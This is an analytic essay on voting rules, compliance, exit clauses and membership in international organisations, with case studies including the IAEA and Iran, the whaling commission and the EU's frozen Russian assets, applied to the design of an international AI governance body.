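Developing countries campaigned against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s, and Forethought reads the literature as showing that weighted bodies also get lower compliance. Yet some states accept very small weights. Britain holds about 3% of the votes and the Netherlands about 1% in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China leads. A bank offers its members loans, contracts and a return on their capital, and has little power over how they govern themselves. States that want access to chips or models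 might accept a small vote in a body that distributes them, but they have much less reason to accept one in a body that only imposes restrictions.

Two institutions have reduced this problem while keeping weighted votes. The IMF's equal allotment gives small members slightly more votes than their financial contributions alone would, but it makes up only about 5% of all votes. The World Bank's insurance agency adds enough extra votes to give developed and developing countries equal totals. Forethought tentatively considers weighted voting feasible among Western allies. That seems right, but a body limited to those allies would exclude China and most of the states with small weights.

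### Majorities in separate groups

Concurrent majorities protect both weak and strong members. Each state keeps one vote, but a decision needs a majority in each of several groups as well as overall.

The council of the International Seabed Authority has 36 members in four chambers: four large consumers of seabed minerals, four large investors in seabed mining, four exporters of the same minerals from land, and 24 developing states. A decision on substance needs two thirds of the council and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. When everyone votes, it normally takes 13 members to block a decision. Three of the four investors can also block one, even if the other 33 members support it. Decisions on sharing mining revenue require consensus.

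President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement that created the Authority's chambers, but the full Senate has never voted on it, so the obstacle to American membership since then has again been in Washington. Forethought attributes the American absence to the Authority's lack of weighted votes, which is probably too simple an explanation.

Under the original text of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a two-thirds vote could speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list if the states in favour also accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption of those chemicals. This gave the most weight to the countries that consumed the most. In 1990 the members replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries, while keeping the overall two-thirds requirement.

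The parties must try for consensus first, and have normally reached it. But a vote under this rule would bind every party, including those that lost, without a new round of ratification, which few environmental treaties allow. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had also set up a fund to pay for developing countries' switch to other chemicals. The fund probably mattered more than the voting rule. But without the requirement for a separate majority of developing countries, China and India would have been joining a treaty whose terms others could tighten even if most developing states objected.

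The EU's ministers use a different double test. An ordinary qualified majority requires 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Three large states could block a decision on population alone, so the treaty requires at least four states to oppose it. An AI body that weights votes by computing power could adopt a similar rule and require, for example, at least three members to block a decision. This would formally remove the American veto, but it would also remove much of the United States' reason to join.

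An AI treaty that used groups would presumably put the leading developers in one and all other states in another. If the first group contained only the United States and China, the wording of the voting rule would determine whether either could block a decision alone. If a decision needed a majority *in favour* in each group, both would have to agree, so each would have a veto. Under the Seabed Authority's wording, a decision fails only if a majority of a group is *against* it, so neither could block it alone. In a group of five, if all five voted, three would have to object to block a decision under either wording, so the two powers would need a third state to join them.

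The treaty would also need a rule for moving states between groups. China still counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol, even though its economy has grown greatly since it joined more than thirty years ago.

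## Why outvoted states comply, ignore the decision or leave

No international body can force the United States or China to carry out a decision. A government that loses a vote can obey, ignore the result or leave, and it has little reason to obey unless staying in good standing is worth more than what it loses this time. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) models that choice and identifies when a voting rule is self-enforcing, meaning that members obey it out of their own interest.

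### The model

In each round, the members vote on whether to act together, for example by adopting a common limit, and then each decides whether to go along. Acting brings every member a benefit *B* only if all of them act. A member's cost of acting may be low (*L*, below *B*) or high (*H*, above *B*). Only members with a low cost want to act.

Unanimity needs no enforcement, because the body acts only when every member wants to. Under majority rule, an outvoted member pays *H* for a benefit of *B*, so it would gain *H* − *B* by defecting. In the model, the others respond by ending all cooperation for good. The outvoted member therefore obeys only if

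*H* − *B* ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × *U*.

*U* is the average value of the arrangement to a member per round. The weight *d*, between 0 and 1, is how much the member cares about the next round compared with this one. All later rounds together have a weight of *d*/(1 − *d*), so the future counts as much as nine present rounds at *d* = 0.9 but only one at *d* = 0.5.

If the best majority rule fails this test, the best rule that passes is unanimity. Raising the threshold from two thirds to nine tenths does not help, because an outvoted member would still gain just as much by defecting.

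Take three states with *B* = 1, *L* = 0.5, *H* = 1.8 and a two-of-three rule. A state that wanted to act gains 0.5 when the body acts, and an outvoted state loses 0.8. If all three are in favour, each gains 0.5. If two are in favour, the group gains 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2, or about 0.067 per state. Suppose each state is equally likely to favour or oppose action, whatever the others think. The chance that all three are in favour is then 1/8, and the chance that exactly two are is 3/8, so

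*U* = 1/8 × 0.5 + 3/8 × 0.067 = 0.0875.

The outvoted state obeys if *d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 0.8 ÷ 0.0875, or about 9.1, which means *d* must be at least 0.90. The table shows the same calculation for states that usually split and states that usually agree.

| States' views | Chance all three favour action | Chance exactly two do | Value per round, two of three | Value per round, unanimity | Lowest *d* for two of three |
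|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually split | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.94 |
| Independent | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.0875 | 0.0625 | 0.90 |
| Like-minded | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.185 | 0.175 | 0.81 |

Majority voting is easiest to sustain among like-minded states, but they gain little from it compared with unanimity. It is hardest to sustain among states that usually split, even though it makes the body more than twice as valuable to them as unanimity would. Members of a body made up of strategic rivals are likely to split this often.

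The weight *d* depends partly on how often the body decides. If the body takes one decision a year, a government that values next year's gains at 80% of this year's has a *d* of 0.8 and would disobey in all three cases. If the body took four equally important decisions a year, the next one would be only three months away, so *d* would rise to about 0.95 and the government would obey in all three. *d* falls if a government may soon lose office or expects not to need the body for long. A government that expected to win a decisive lead in AI within a few years would have little reason to care about later decisions.

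These thresholds are probably too low, because the punishment in the model is so severe. Maggi and Morelli concede that members would be tempted to forgive a breach and start again, and suggest that expelling the offender would deter breaches equally well. Real bodies often stop short of expulsion. The OPCW's members took away Syria's vote but let it remain a member.

### Grave issues, technical issues and compensation

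The model also covers bodies that decide both grave and technical matters. Suppose half of the three states' decisions are technical, with a high cost of 1.4 instead of 1.8, so that an outvoted state gains only 0.4 by defecting. If views are independent, majority voting on everything requires a *d* of about 0.88, because an outvoted state gains most by defecting on grave issues. Requiring unanimity on grave issues and a majority on technical ones lowers the required *d* to 0.80. When *d* is between 0.80 and 0.88, this mixed rule is the best one that states will comply with.

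An AI body could follow this by deciding test methods by majority vote and requiring unanimity for limits on developers. But the model shows only that unanimity is the best available rule for setting those limits, not that members would ever agree on any limits.

The EU decided a grave issue by majority vote in September 2015, when its ministers agreed to share out 120,000 asylum seekers over the objections of Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Hungary accepted none of them, even after losing twice at the EU's court. Romania accepted about 700. Poland had voted for the scheme, but a new government came to office that autumn and accepted none either. The EU has a court, a large budget and decades of future business that its members could lose, but these were not enough to make every state comply.

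Compensation can make outvoted states more willing to comply. If the two winning states in the example each pay the loser 0.15, its gain from defecting falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the lowest *d* falls from 0.90 to 0.85. The winners must be willing to pay, and larger payments could tempt supporters to vote no in order to collect them. Compensation for AI limits would also be hard to arrange, because the likely losers are the United States and China, and few other countries could offer either of them enough.

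### States that know which side they will be on

Maggi and Morelli assume that states choose the voting rule without knowing which side of future issues they will be on. This assumption is reasonable for a body with a wide and changing agenda, but much less so for one that sets limits on advanced AI, because the American and Chinese governments know that the limits would fall mainly on their own developers.

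Compliance is sensitive to the assumption that each state favours action half the time. Suppose one of the three states expects to favour action only 40% of the time, while the others remain at 50% and all views are independent. The arrangement is then worth only 0.03 per round to that state, which obeys only if *d* is at least 0.96. If the state expects to favour action less than about 35% of the time, majority voting makes it worse off on average, and it will not obey however patient it is.

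Power has a similar effect, because a state with good alternatives loses less if cooperation ends. Maggi and Morelli suggest that in some such cases the best rule would give only the powerful members a veto, though they did not work this out formally. This fits the 1945 bargain over the UN veto.

The basic model also assumes that action fails unless every member takes part. When a smaller group can act usefully, the best rule for impatient states lets those who voted yes go ahead if there are enough of them, and binds nobody else. However, this version assumes that states outside the group get little or none of the benefit. Members of an AI body could keep test results from a state that stayed out, but that state would still benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe. Its developers could also gain ground on those in member states. Even governments that wanted a limit would then be tempted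 to stay out while others accepted it.

### Iran and the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states without nuclear weapons are keeping their promises under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its 35-member board decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting. The table shows some of its votes on Iran.

| Date | Decision | For, against, abstained | What Iran did next |
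|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 27, 3, 5 | Ended voluntary extra inspections and resumed enriching uranium |
| June 2022 | Demand cooperation over unexplained uranium traces | 30, 2, 3 | Removed 27 IAEA cameras |
| November 2024 | Demand cooperation and order a full report | 19, 3, 12 | Announced new advanced centrifuges |
| June 2025 | Find Iran in non-compliance | 19, 3, 11 | Announced a new enrichment plant; suspended cooperation after Israel and the United States bombed its sites |
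| November 2025 | Demand access and an account of its uranium | 19, 3, 12 | Declared a recent inspection deal void |
| June 2026 | Repeat the demand | 21, 3, 10 | Kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |
| September 2026 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23, 3, 8 | Offered inspections only as part of a wider deal |

The board's September 2026 resolution passed, but it would have failed by one vote under the OPCW council's rule, which requires two thirds of all members. Russia and China voted against it, but only Iran, which had no seat on the board, had to act on it.

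Iran has not complied. The IAEA's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran has also kept inspectors out of the Isfahan enrichment plant that it declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency has been unable to check the status of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026).

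The bombing makes it hard to tell how much the votes influenced Iran. Israel attacked the day after the non-compliance finding, and fighting resumed in February 2026. Iran's ambassador called safe access to the sites "materially impossible", and in November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). The United States, Britain, France and Germany say there is no technical obstacle. The earlier votes, in 2006, 2022 and 2024, are clearer evidence. Iran cut back monitoring or expanded enrichment after them, although it may have planned some of these steps anyway.

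The model helps to explain Iran's refusal since the strikes. Opening the sites could show Iran's enemies what uranium survived and where to aim next, so complying is very risky. Iran also has less to lose, because UN sanctions had already returned in September 2025. Further punishment would have to come from the Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Security Council action as unlikely. It also reports that President Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification within a diplomatic agreement, which in the model's terms is a request for compensation.

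So far Iran has refused access without leaving the treaty. In September a member of parliament proposed withdrawal, arguing that membership brought Iran only harm. The Egyptian news site Vetogate reported that another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said higher officials had directed that Iran stay in. He thought Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon, because even announcing an exit could bring further harm. On 23 November the head of parliament's national security committee said that it was ready to pass an exit law quickly if the leadership decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

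A state that refuses access but stays a member can still use the threat of leaving to bargain. North Korea instead left the IAEA in June 1994, three days after the agency's board cut off most of the country's technical aid.

### Japan and the whaling commission

Japan formally complied with the International Whaling Commission's majority decision to ban commercial whaling, worked around it for three decades and then left the commission. Whaling countries had set up the commission under a 1946 treaty to manage their industry, but many states that opposed whaling joined later. Changing the catch limits requires three quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. In 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season.

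The whaling treaty lets an outvoted state exempt itself from a decision by objecting within 90 days. Norway objected to the ban on commercial whaling and still hunts whales commercially. Japan objected too, but agreed to withdraw its objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. Its acceptance of the ban therefore depended on a threat from outside the commission. Japan then killed whales under a clause that allows hunting for research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify. Japan stopped for a season and returned with a new programme.

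In September 2018 Japan proposed resuming commercial whaling of abundant species and making catch limits easier to change. The proposal lost by 41 votes to 27. A change that needed a three-quarters majority would have required 51 of those 68 votes. This high threshold protected the ban because the ban was already in force, whereas high thresholds usually protect the minority.

Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the International Whaling Commission, and its membership ended on 30 June 2019. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where its research permits had covered 333 minke whales a year, so the members that opposed whaling got part of what they wanted.

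Japan left the International Whaling Commission even though whaling was a tiny part of its economy, and on a simple reading of the model, such a small stake should have made compliance easy. But it had been losing the same argument since 1982 and had no reason to expect a different result, so further membership offered it very little. An AI body with a permanent majority in favor of limits could lose a developer state in the same way, with a far larger industry at stake.

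### Exit clauses

Many treaties let members withdraw lawfully. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *Insuring the weak* that states ask for this right when they expect to be outvoted and have no veto. By "weak" they mean states in a weak position under the rules, which can include a rich country whose views differ from the majority's.

Suppose membership is worth 10 to such a state at first, and leaving without an exit clause would make it 4 worse off than if it had never joined. The majority could adopt policies that harm the state by up to 14 before it would leave, which would reduce the value of its membership to −4. A government that foresaw this would not join. If an exit clause let the state leave freely, the majority could harm it by at most 10 before it would leave. With a veto, the state could keep the whole 10. The majority would usually rather offer an exit clause than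 a veto, because the clause leaves the majority more room to change policy.

The pattern among 264 organisations created since the Second World War fits this argument.

| Decision rule | Organisations | With an exit clause |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 (41%) |
| Majority, one vote each | 122 | 70 (57%) |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 (77%) |

Daßler and colleagues estimate that the chance of an exit clause is about 40% under unanimity and almost 70% under the other voting rules, after controlling for the treaty's subject, differences among the members and other factors. They do not claim that the voting rule causes the clause, since founders choose both at the same time. Exit clauses were also more common where the founding members differed more in material power, as they would in most AI bodies that included the United States or China.

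On this account, a right to leave does not necessarily lead to more departures, because the majority holds back to keep outvoted members from leaving. The risk of departures rises when the body's purpose changes, as it did at the whaling commission.

Exit clauses are riskier when a state can gain by leaving while others remain bound. A state that left a treaty limiting AI training, for example, could move ahead of competitors still observing the limit. The International Criminal Court deals with a related problem by requiring a year's notice and keeping a departing state bound in cases already open. An AI treaty could similarly keep its limits and inspections in force throughout the notice period. But a year may not be long enough for the remaining members to respond, and a government that had decided to leave would have little to lose by turning inspectors away early.

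## How much of the deadlock the rule explains

Bodies that work by consensus may deadlock because any member can block a decision. But it is also possible that states that already disagree insist on consensus when they set up a body, and would have deadlocked under any rule. If so, changing the rule would achieve little.

A simple comparison of organisations cannot show whether deadlock comes from the voting rule or from divisions among members. Suppose there are 100 bodies and the voting rule has no effect. Fifty have like-minded members and settle 80% of the proposals before them, and fifty have divided members and settle 20%. Forty of the like-minded bodies and ten of the divided ones use majority voting, and the rest use consensus. The majority bodies will then settle 68% of proposals on average and the consensus bodies 32%, a 36-point gap caused entirely by differences in membership.

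### Which states choose which rule

States choose their voting rules in roughly this pattern. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) recorded the original voting rules of 266 organisations created since 1944. About 44% used majority voting with equal votes, 35% used unanimity or consensus and 18% used weighted votes. The table shows how much certain features changed the estimated chance that founders would pick a given rule.

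| Feature of the organisation | Rule it makes more likely | Change in the estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with international security | Unanimity or consensus | +48 percentage points |
| Deals with economics, but is not a bank or commodity body | Unanimity or consensus | +36 |
| Is a bank or fund | Weighted votes | +76 |
| Manages trade in a commodity | Weighted votes | +30 |
| Has a major power among its founders | Weighted votes | +8 |

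Governments therefore tend to keep their vetoes where they have most to lose, and those are also the subjects on which agreement is hardest.

The range of subjects a body covers also matters. In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) compared 72 organisations and found that members had given up fewer of their vetoes in those with a broad remit. If AI bodies follow this pattern, states would give up their vetoes more readily in a body that only sets test methods for AI models than in one that covers AI policy as a whole.

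One organisation in the sample, the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation, has two nuclear-armed rivals, India and Pakistan, among its founders. It takes every decision by consensus and scores zero on pooling. Its 2016 summit in Islamabad collapsed when India and several other members refused to attend after an attack on an Indian army base, and majority voting would probably not have changed their minds.

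Blake and Payton count consensus as a form of unanimity. Gould (2016) counts it separately in *What Consensus?*, a conference draft covering 219 organisations, and finds that it has spread quickly. Consensus is the main rule in 27% of the organisations founded from 1945 to 1989 and in 60% of those founded from 1990 to 2012. Among peace and security bodies the figure is 64%.

The two datasets give opposite results on how the number of founding members affects the choice of voting rule. In Blake and Payton's estimates, the chance that a body adopts unanimity or consensus falls from about half with five founding members to almost zero with more than forty. Gould finds that consensus becomes more likely as the number of founders grows. Part of the difference may be explained by the fact that consensus requires only that no member objects, which is easier to get from a large group than the yes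 vote from every member that unanimity requires.

Gould also finds that democracies are more likely to choose consensus. With other factors at their averages, the estimated chance of choosing it rises from 22% for the least democratic group of founders to about 65% for the most democratic. Gould attributes this to elected leaders preferring to bargain without a recorded vote that opponents at home could use against them. That is plausible, but the data show only which governments choose consensus, not why.

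The word "consensus" also covers different rules. At the International Renewable Energy Agency, a decision counts as consensus if no more than two members object. At the IMF's executive board, the chair looks for a position whose supporters would have enough weighted votes to win. Lockwood Payton (2010) points out that many organisations have formal voting rules in their charters but usually decide by consensus. The written rule can still affect the result because members can fall back on a vote.

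### Comparing organisations with their own past

Four political scientists tried to isolate the effect of the voting rule by comparing each organisation with itself over time. They counted the decisions that the main bodies of 30 international organisations took each year from 1980 to 2011. Half were global and half regional, and for the UN they used the Security Council. Their statistical model gives every organisation its own baseline (a method called fixed effects), so a permanent difference between, say, the EU and the whaling commission cannot produce the result. It also controls for shocks that hit all the organisations in the same year.

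Two indexes measure an organisation's output by its growth. The long-term index compares the number of decisions in a year with the average over all earlier years, while the short-term index uses only the previous three years. A score of 1 means no change.

The pooling score was 0.12 at the sample's 25th percentile and 0.37 at its 75th. Moving from the lower score to the higher is associated with a rise of 0.14 in the long-term index. The index is logarithmic, so this does not mean 14% more decisions. For comparison, the EU's index rose by 0.04, or about 120 decisions, from 2010 to 2011, after the Lisbon Treaty had extended majority voting.

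The short-term effect of extending majority voting depended on how much an organisation already voted. Bodies that voted a good deal, such as the African Union in 2004, soon took more decisions. In bodies that ran on consensus, the estimated effect was negative. A consensus body for AI that switched to voting might therefore wait some years for any benefit.

The study also looked at two other features of design:

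- **Delegation**, the powers that members hand to independent staff or courts, went with fewer decisions when taken alone. An increase from the lower quartile to the upper one cut the short-term index from 1.14 to 1.02. For the whaling commission in 1991, that would have meant four resolutions instead of six. The researchers suggest that governments spend time and effort supervising staff who develop aims of their own.
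- **Access for outside groups**, such as campaigners, businesses and scientists, helped only where vetoes were weak. Going from little access to a lot lowered the long-term index by 0.17 in the organisations with the least pooling and raised it by 0.24 in those with the most. Outside groups can supply expertise and draft proposals, but under consensus a single government can throw their work away.

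The main finding is less secure than the figure of 0.14 makes it look. The effect of pooling stays positive but loses statistical significance if the model makes no allowance for year-to-year shocks. It also loses significance if the model omits the separate baselines or lets the effect of pooling depend on the level of delegation. But it remains significant when the researchers leave out the UN and the EU, or the Cold War years.

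Separate baselines also cannot account for changes in relations between members. If members grow friendlier, they may adopt majority voting and also take more decisions simply because they get along better. The researchers tried to allow for this by measuring how similarly members vote in the UN General Assembly. But more disagreement on that measure went with more decisions in one version of the model and fewer in another, so the measure probably captures little of what members disagree about inside a specialised body.

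A count of decisions also doesn't measure how much each one matters. The weak mandate that the autonomous-weapons conference adopted in November 2026 would count the same as a mandate to negotiate a ban.

Nor can the voting rule explain the rise in Security Council vetoes after 2014, because the rule did not change.

### The European Union and the frozen Russian assets

The EU's 27 governments must decide foreign policy unanimously, and Hungary often used its veto under Viktor Orbán, its prime minister until 2026. For example, it blocked EU money meant to repay members for weapons they had given Ukraine.

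In 2022 the EU froze about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of it at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. The freeze would lapse unless all 27 members renewed it every six months, and Hungary repeatedly threatened to refuse (MIA, *EU agrees to freeze Russian state assets indefinitely*, 2025). On 12 December 2025, ministers moved the freeze to Article 122 of the EU treaties, which covers severe economic difficulties and needs only a qualified majority. An official said the point was to stop Hungary undermining Europe's leverage in peace talks (bne IntelliNews, *EU to indefinitely freeze Russia's frozen assets to dodge Hungarian veto*).

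*Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) explains that the new regulation also stops any one government from ending the freeze by withholding its consent. The freeze now continues by default until a qualified majority votes to end it on a proposal from the European Commission, which must review the measure every year.

Hungary and Slovakia opposed the change. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly put on record that it should not set a precedent. Even if those four had also voted against it, the six states could not have blocked the decision, because they have only about a fifth of the EU's population.

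IEP@BU's *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* instead argues that Hungary and its partners chose not to object because the consequences of obstructing such a large majority had become too severe. That cannot be true of the freeze itself, because Hungary had no veto once the legal basis had changed. At most, it could have forced ministers to hold a meeting by refusing to let them vote in writing.

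But Hungary had never carried out its threat. It had agreed to every renewal since 2022, including the one in January 2025, after the Commission gave it assurances about energy supplies. The freeze might have survived under unanimity, with Hungary winning occasional concessions. The new rule clearly removed Hungary's bargaining power.

The voting rule explains much less about the other half of the plan, which was to lend the frozen money to Ukraine. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said on 15 December that a qualified majority could approve such a loan under Article 122, and that the EU could not reach the unanimity the alternatives required. Within days, the EU's leaders chose one of those alternatives. Max Planck Society's *Frozen assets* describes it as a €90 billion loan that the EU would finance by borrowing.

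| Step | Agreement needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renew the freeze, 2022 to 2025 | Unanimity every six months | Renewed every time, despite Hungarian threats |
| Freeze the assets until further notice | Qualified majority | Adopted over Hungarian and Slovak opposition |
| Lend Ukraine the frozen money | Qualified majority, according to Merz | Set aside after Belgium objected |
| Lend Ukraine €90 billion from EU borrowing | Unanimity to adjust the budget, then a qualified majority | Leaders agreed, exempting Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia from the cost |

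According to Merz, Belgium could not veto the loan. But the money was held at Euroclear, in Belgium, and the Belgian government feared that Russia would sue or retaliate and leave Belgium to pay. The other governments were not willing to override the country where the money was held. Hungary could veto the budget change, but agreed to let it pass once the others had exempted it from the cost. IEP@BU's argument fits this decision better than it fits the freeze.

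### Legal objections and later events

Orbán called the switch to Article 122 unlawful, and some lawyers with no sympathy for his position agree. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is still mainly a foreign-policy measure, so deciding it by qualified majority breaks the treaties. The Council answers that Russia's war has caused serious economic difficulties inside the EU.

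The regulation's own terms give the Council little support, because only one of the three conditions for releasing the assets is plainly economic. That condition is that Russia's actions no longer threaten Europe's economy. The other two require Russia to stop the war and pay Ukraine reparations.

The courts have yet to settle the question. In September 2026 the EU's General Court dismissed a Hungarian case because the court had no jurisdiction over foreign-policy decisions, as Euronews' *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset aid* (2026) reports. That case concerned an earlier decision to spend the profits from the assets, according to Money.pl's *Klęska Węgier przed sądem UE. Chodzi o zamrożone aktywa Rosji* (2026). The court probably could hear a challenge to the December regulation, because the Council chose an economic legal basis, which the court can review. The Russian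 central bank has also sued the Council. In October the court let twelve member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign-policy chief take part in that case, Kazakov reports.

Kreilinger warns that governments that resent the manoeuvre could also retaliate by vetoing other decisions that still need unanimity. The same could happen in an AI body that used majority voting for some matters and unanimity for others.

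By September 2026 Hungary had a new government, which was expelling ten Russian diplomats. Within a year, the voting rule for the freeze had changed, and then so had the views of Hungary, the member most likely to block it. Either change could have removed the threat to the assets, so it is hard to say how much the new rule still matters.

Eleven EU governments, including France and Germany, wrote that month to ask for more majority voting in foreign policy. They also want members to stop holding up foreign-policy decisions over unrelated disputes. Without such changes, they wrote, "we will have legitimacy but no strength" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*). The eleven are fewer than half of the EU's members, and a general move to majority voting would itself need unanimity.

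EU governments also create vetoes that the treaties do not require. BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?* points out that nothing in the treaties requires unanimity at the intermediate stages of membership talks. Governments wrote that requirement into the framework for each set of talks. This matches the pattern in Blake and Payton's data, where states keep a veto when the outcome matters to them.

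### Applying the evidence to rivals

Avoiding deadlock is probably harder for a body that includes the United States and China than the statistical evidence suggests. The evidence covers only organisations that states had already agreed to join, so it cannot show how many states would have stayed out under a looser voting rule. The results are also averaged across 30 bodies, few of which ask competing military powers to restrain themselves. An average gain in the number of decisions could come entirely from decisions on budgets, appointments and technical standards.

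The EU comparison looks at the same members under different voting rules, but EU members are not strategic rivals. Hungary risked losing EU funds and access to a large market, and freezing the assets required nothing from it. If one minor power kept blocking reports or test methods in an AI body, the situation would be similar, and changing the voting rule could well end the deadlock.

On limits for advanced models, the United States and China would be closer to Belgium's position, because most of the developers and data centres are on their territory, just as most of the Russian money was in Belgium. Although Belgium is a small state that depends heavily on its partners, the other EU states chose to borrow €90 billion instead of outvoting it.

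## Membership: rivals inside or outside the body

Loosening a body's voting rule does not solve the problem of a state that never joined. In late 2026, China is outside the network of institutes that test advanced models, and the United States is outside WAICO. Bringing in a rival requires a body's founders to make four decisions: who may apply, who approves an application, what non-members may see and say, and how a member loses its rights.

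### Entry, observers and removal

Entry conditions can keep a state out without naming it. According to the OECD, countries that want to join GPAI must adhere to its AI principles, show that they advance responsible AI "grounded in human rights", have qualified experts to nominate and pay €20,000 a year. Members that wanted to refuse China could cite its human-rights record. Saudi Arabia is a member, so the human-rights condition is evidently open to interpretation.

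If existing members approve newcomers by consensus, a state that gets in early can keep others out. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and has resisted India's application for a decade, arguing that India has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) reports that Russia is blocking Montenegro's entry to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control body, although the Montenegrin government says it meets every condition.

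Some bodies give non-members a lesser status. GPAI's observers, who include businesses and campaign groups, can take part in discussions but not in decisions. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict exports of missile technology, recognises "adherents", which promise to follow its guidelines and in return get technical briefings and meetings with the chair, but no vote. By the end of 2023, only Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia had become adherents, according to Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes*. Few governments seem to want the duties of membership without a vote.

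It is hard to remove a member that has a veto. The UN can expel a member only if the Security Council recommends it, so a permanent member can block its own expulsion. Suspending a member from the UN Human Rights Council takes only two thirds of those voting in the General Assembly, which suspended Russia in April 2022 by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions.

Expulsion can also free an offending state from its obligations. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, and six months later Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Victims of anything Russia did after that date cannot bring a case against it at the court in Strasbourg. The OPCW's members made a better choice with Syria when they took away its vote but held it to all its duties. An AI body that expelled a developer state would lose its inspection rights there when it most wanted them.

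### The case for starting small

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that a body should begin with the states that want the most cooperation and admit others as their views come closer. Its rules will then be stricter than if all the states had written them together.

Suppose five states are deciding how many safety tests a developer must run before releasing a model. A wants ten, B nine, C eight, D four and E two. Each prefers a number closer to its own, and no tests are required now. E would rather have no tests than five or more, because five is further from two than zero is.

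| Founders | Rule | Tests at the start | Once all five are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Consensus | Two to four | The same |
| All five | Majority | Eight | The same, if D and E stay and comply |
| A, B and C | Consensus | Eight to ten, say nine | Nine, but D or E can block any change |
| A, B and C | Majority | Nine | Eight |

Under consensus, the order of entry matters a lot. E's veto holds the number to four if E is a founder, but if E joins later it cannot lower the number from nine, because A and B would object. Under majority voting, latecomers can loosen the rule, though only slightly in this example. A body with strict rules at its founding may therefore still weaken as it grows. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), treats this as a separate problem.

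The argument holds only if the founders can do something useful by themselves and outsiders later want to join. D and E would accept nine tests only if their views changed or membership brought them something else, such as access to the others' findings. Another difficulty is that AI test methods go out of date within months, and the consensus rule that stops E from removing a test would also let E stop the others from adding or replacing one.

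The GATT and the IMF, two of the most successful economic bodies, were open to a wide range of members from early on. Gilligan (2004) points out that India, then among the world's most protectionist states, was in the GATT by 1948, and that former colonies of members later got in easily. The IMF opened in 1946 with 39 members, and its designers wanted as many as possible.

Export controls offer evidence on both sides. Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI recall that India and Mexico at first distrusted the supplier groups, which they thought were denying them advanced technology, but later sought and gained membership in at least one. India joined three between 2016 and 2018.

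China applied to three of the groups in the 2000s, but members had doubts about its record on proliferation, the applications stalled, and it lost interest. Since 2023 China has built export controls of its own that reach far beyond the groups' lists, and has used them to retaliate against the United States and Japan.

The main danger in starting with few members is that the founders may write rules that a latecomer rejects, and a powerful latecomer can set up its own system in the meantime. India had American backing for its membership applications and much to gain from foreign technology. China had less support, and by 2023 it controlled minerals that the founders needed.

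### The case for including rivals early

People who want rivals in from the start assume instead that rules are worth little if they don't cover the states that matter most. They add that governments follow rules more readily when they helped write them, and that regular contact lets each side learn what the other is doing. The drawback is that E's presence cuts nine tests to four at most, as the top row of the table shows.

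Gilligan argues that broad membership and deep commitments conflict only if every member must accept the same obligation. GATT members could each promise a different tariff, so a protectionist newcomer did not force the others to raise theirs. This works in trade because one country's tariff cut is useful even if another country cuts less. It would work less well for a limit on AI, since one member might not run ten tests on every model if a competitor ran two and released first.

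### Wassenaar: a rival among the founders

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the closest security precedent for a body that includes a rival. Its 42 member states coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee of 17 Western-aligned countries that restricted sales to the communist states. Any COCOM member could veto another's export of a listed item.

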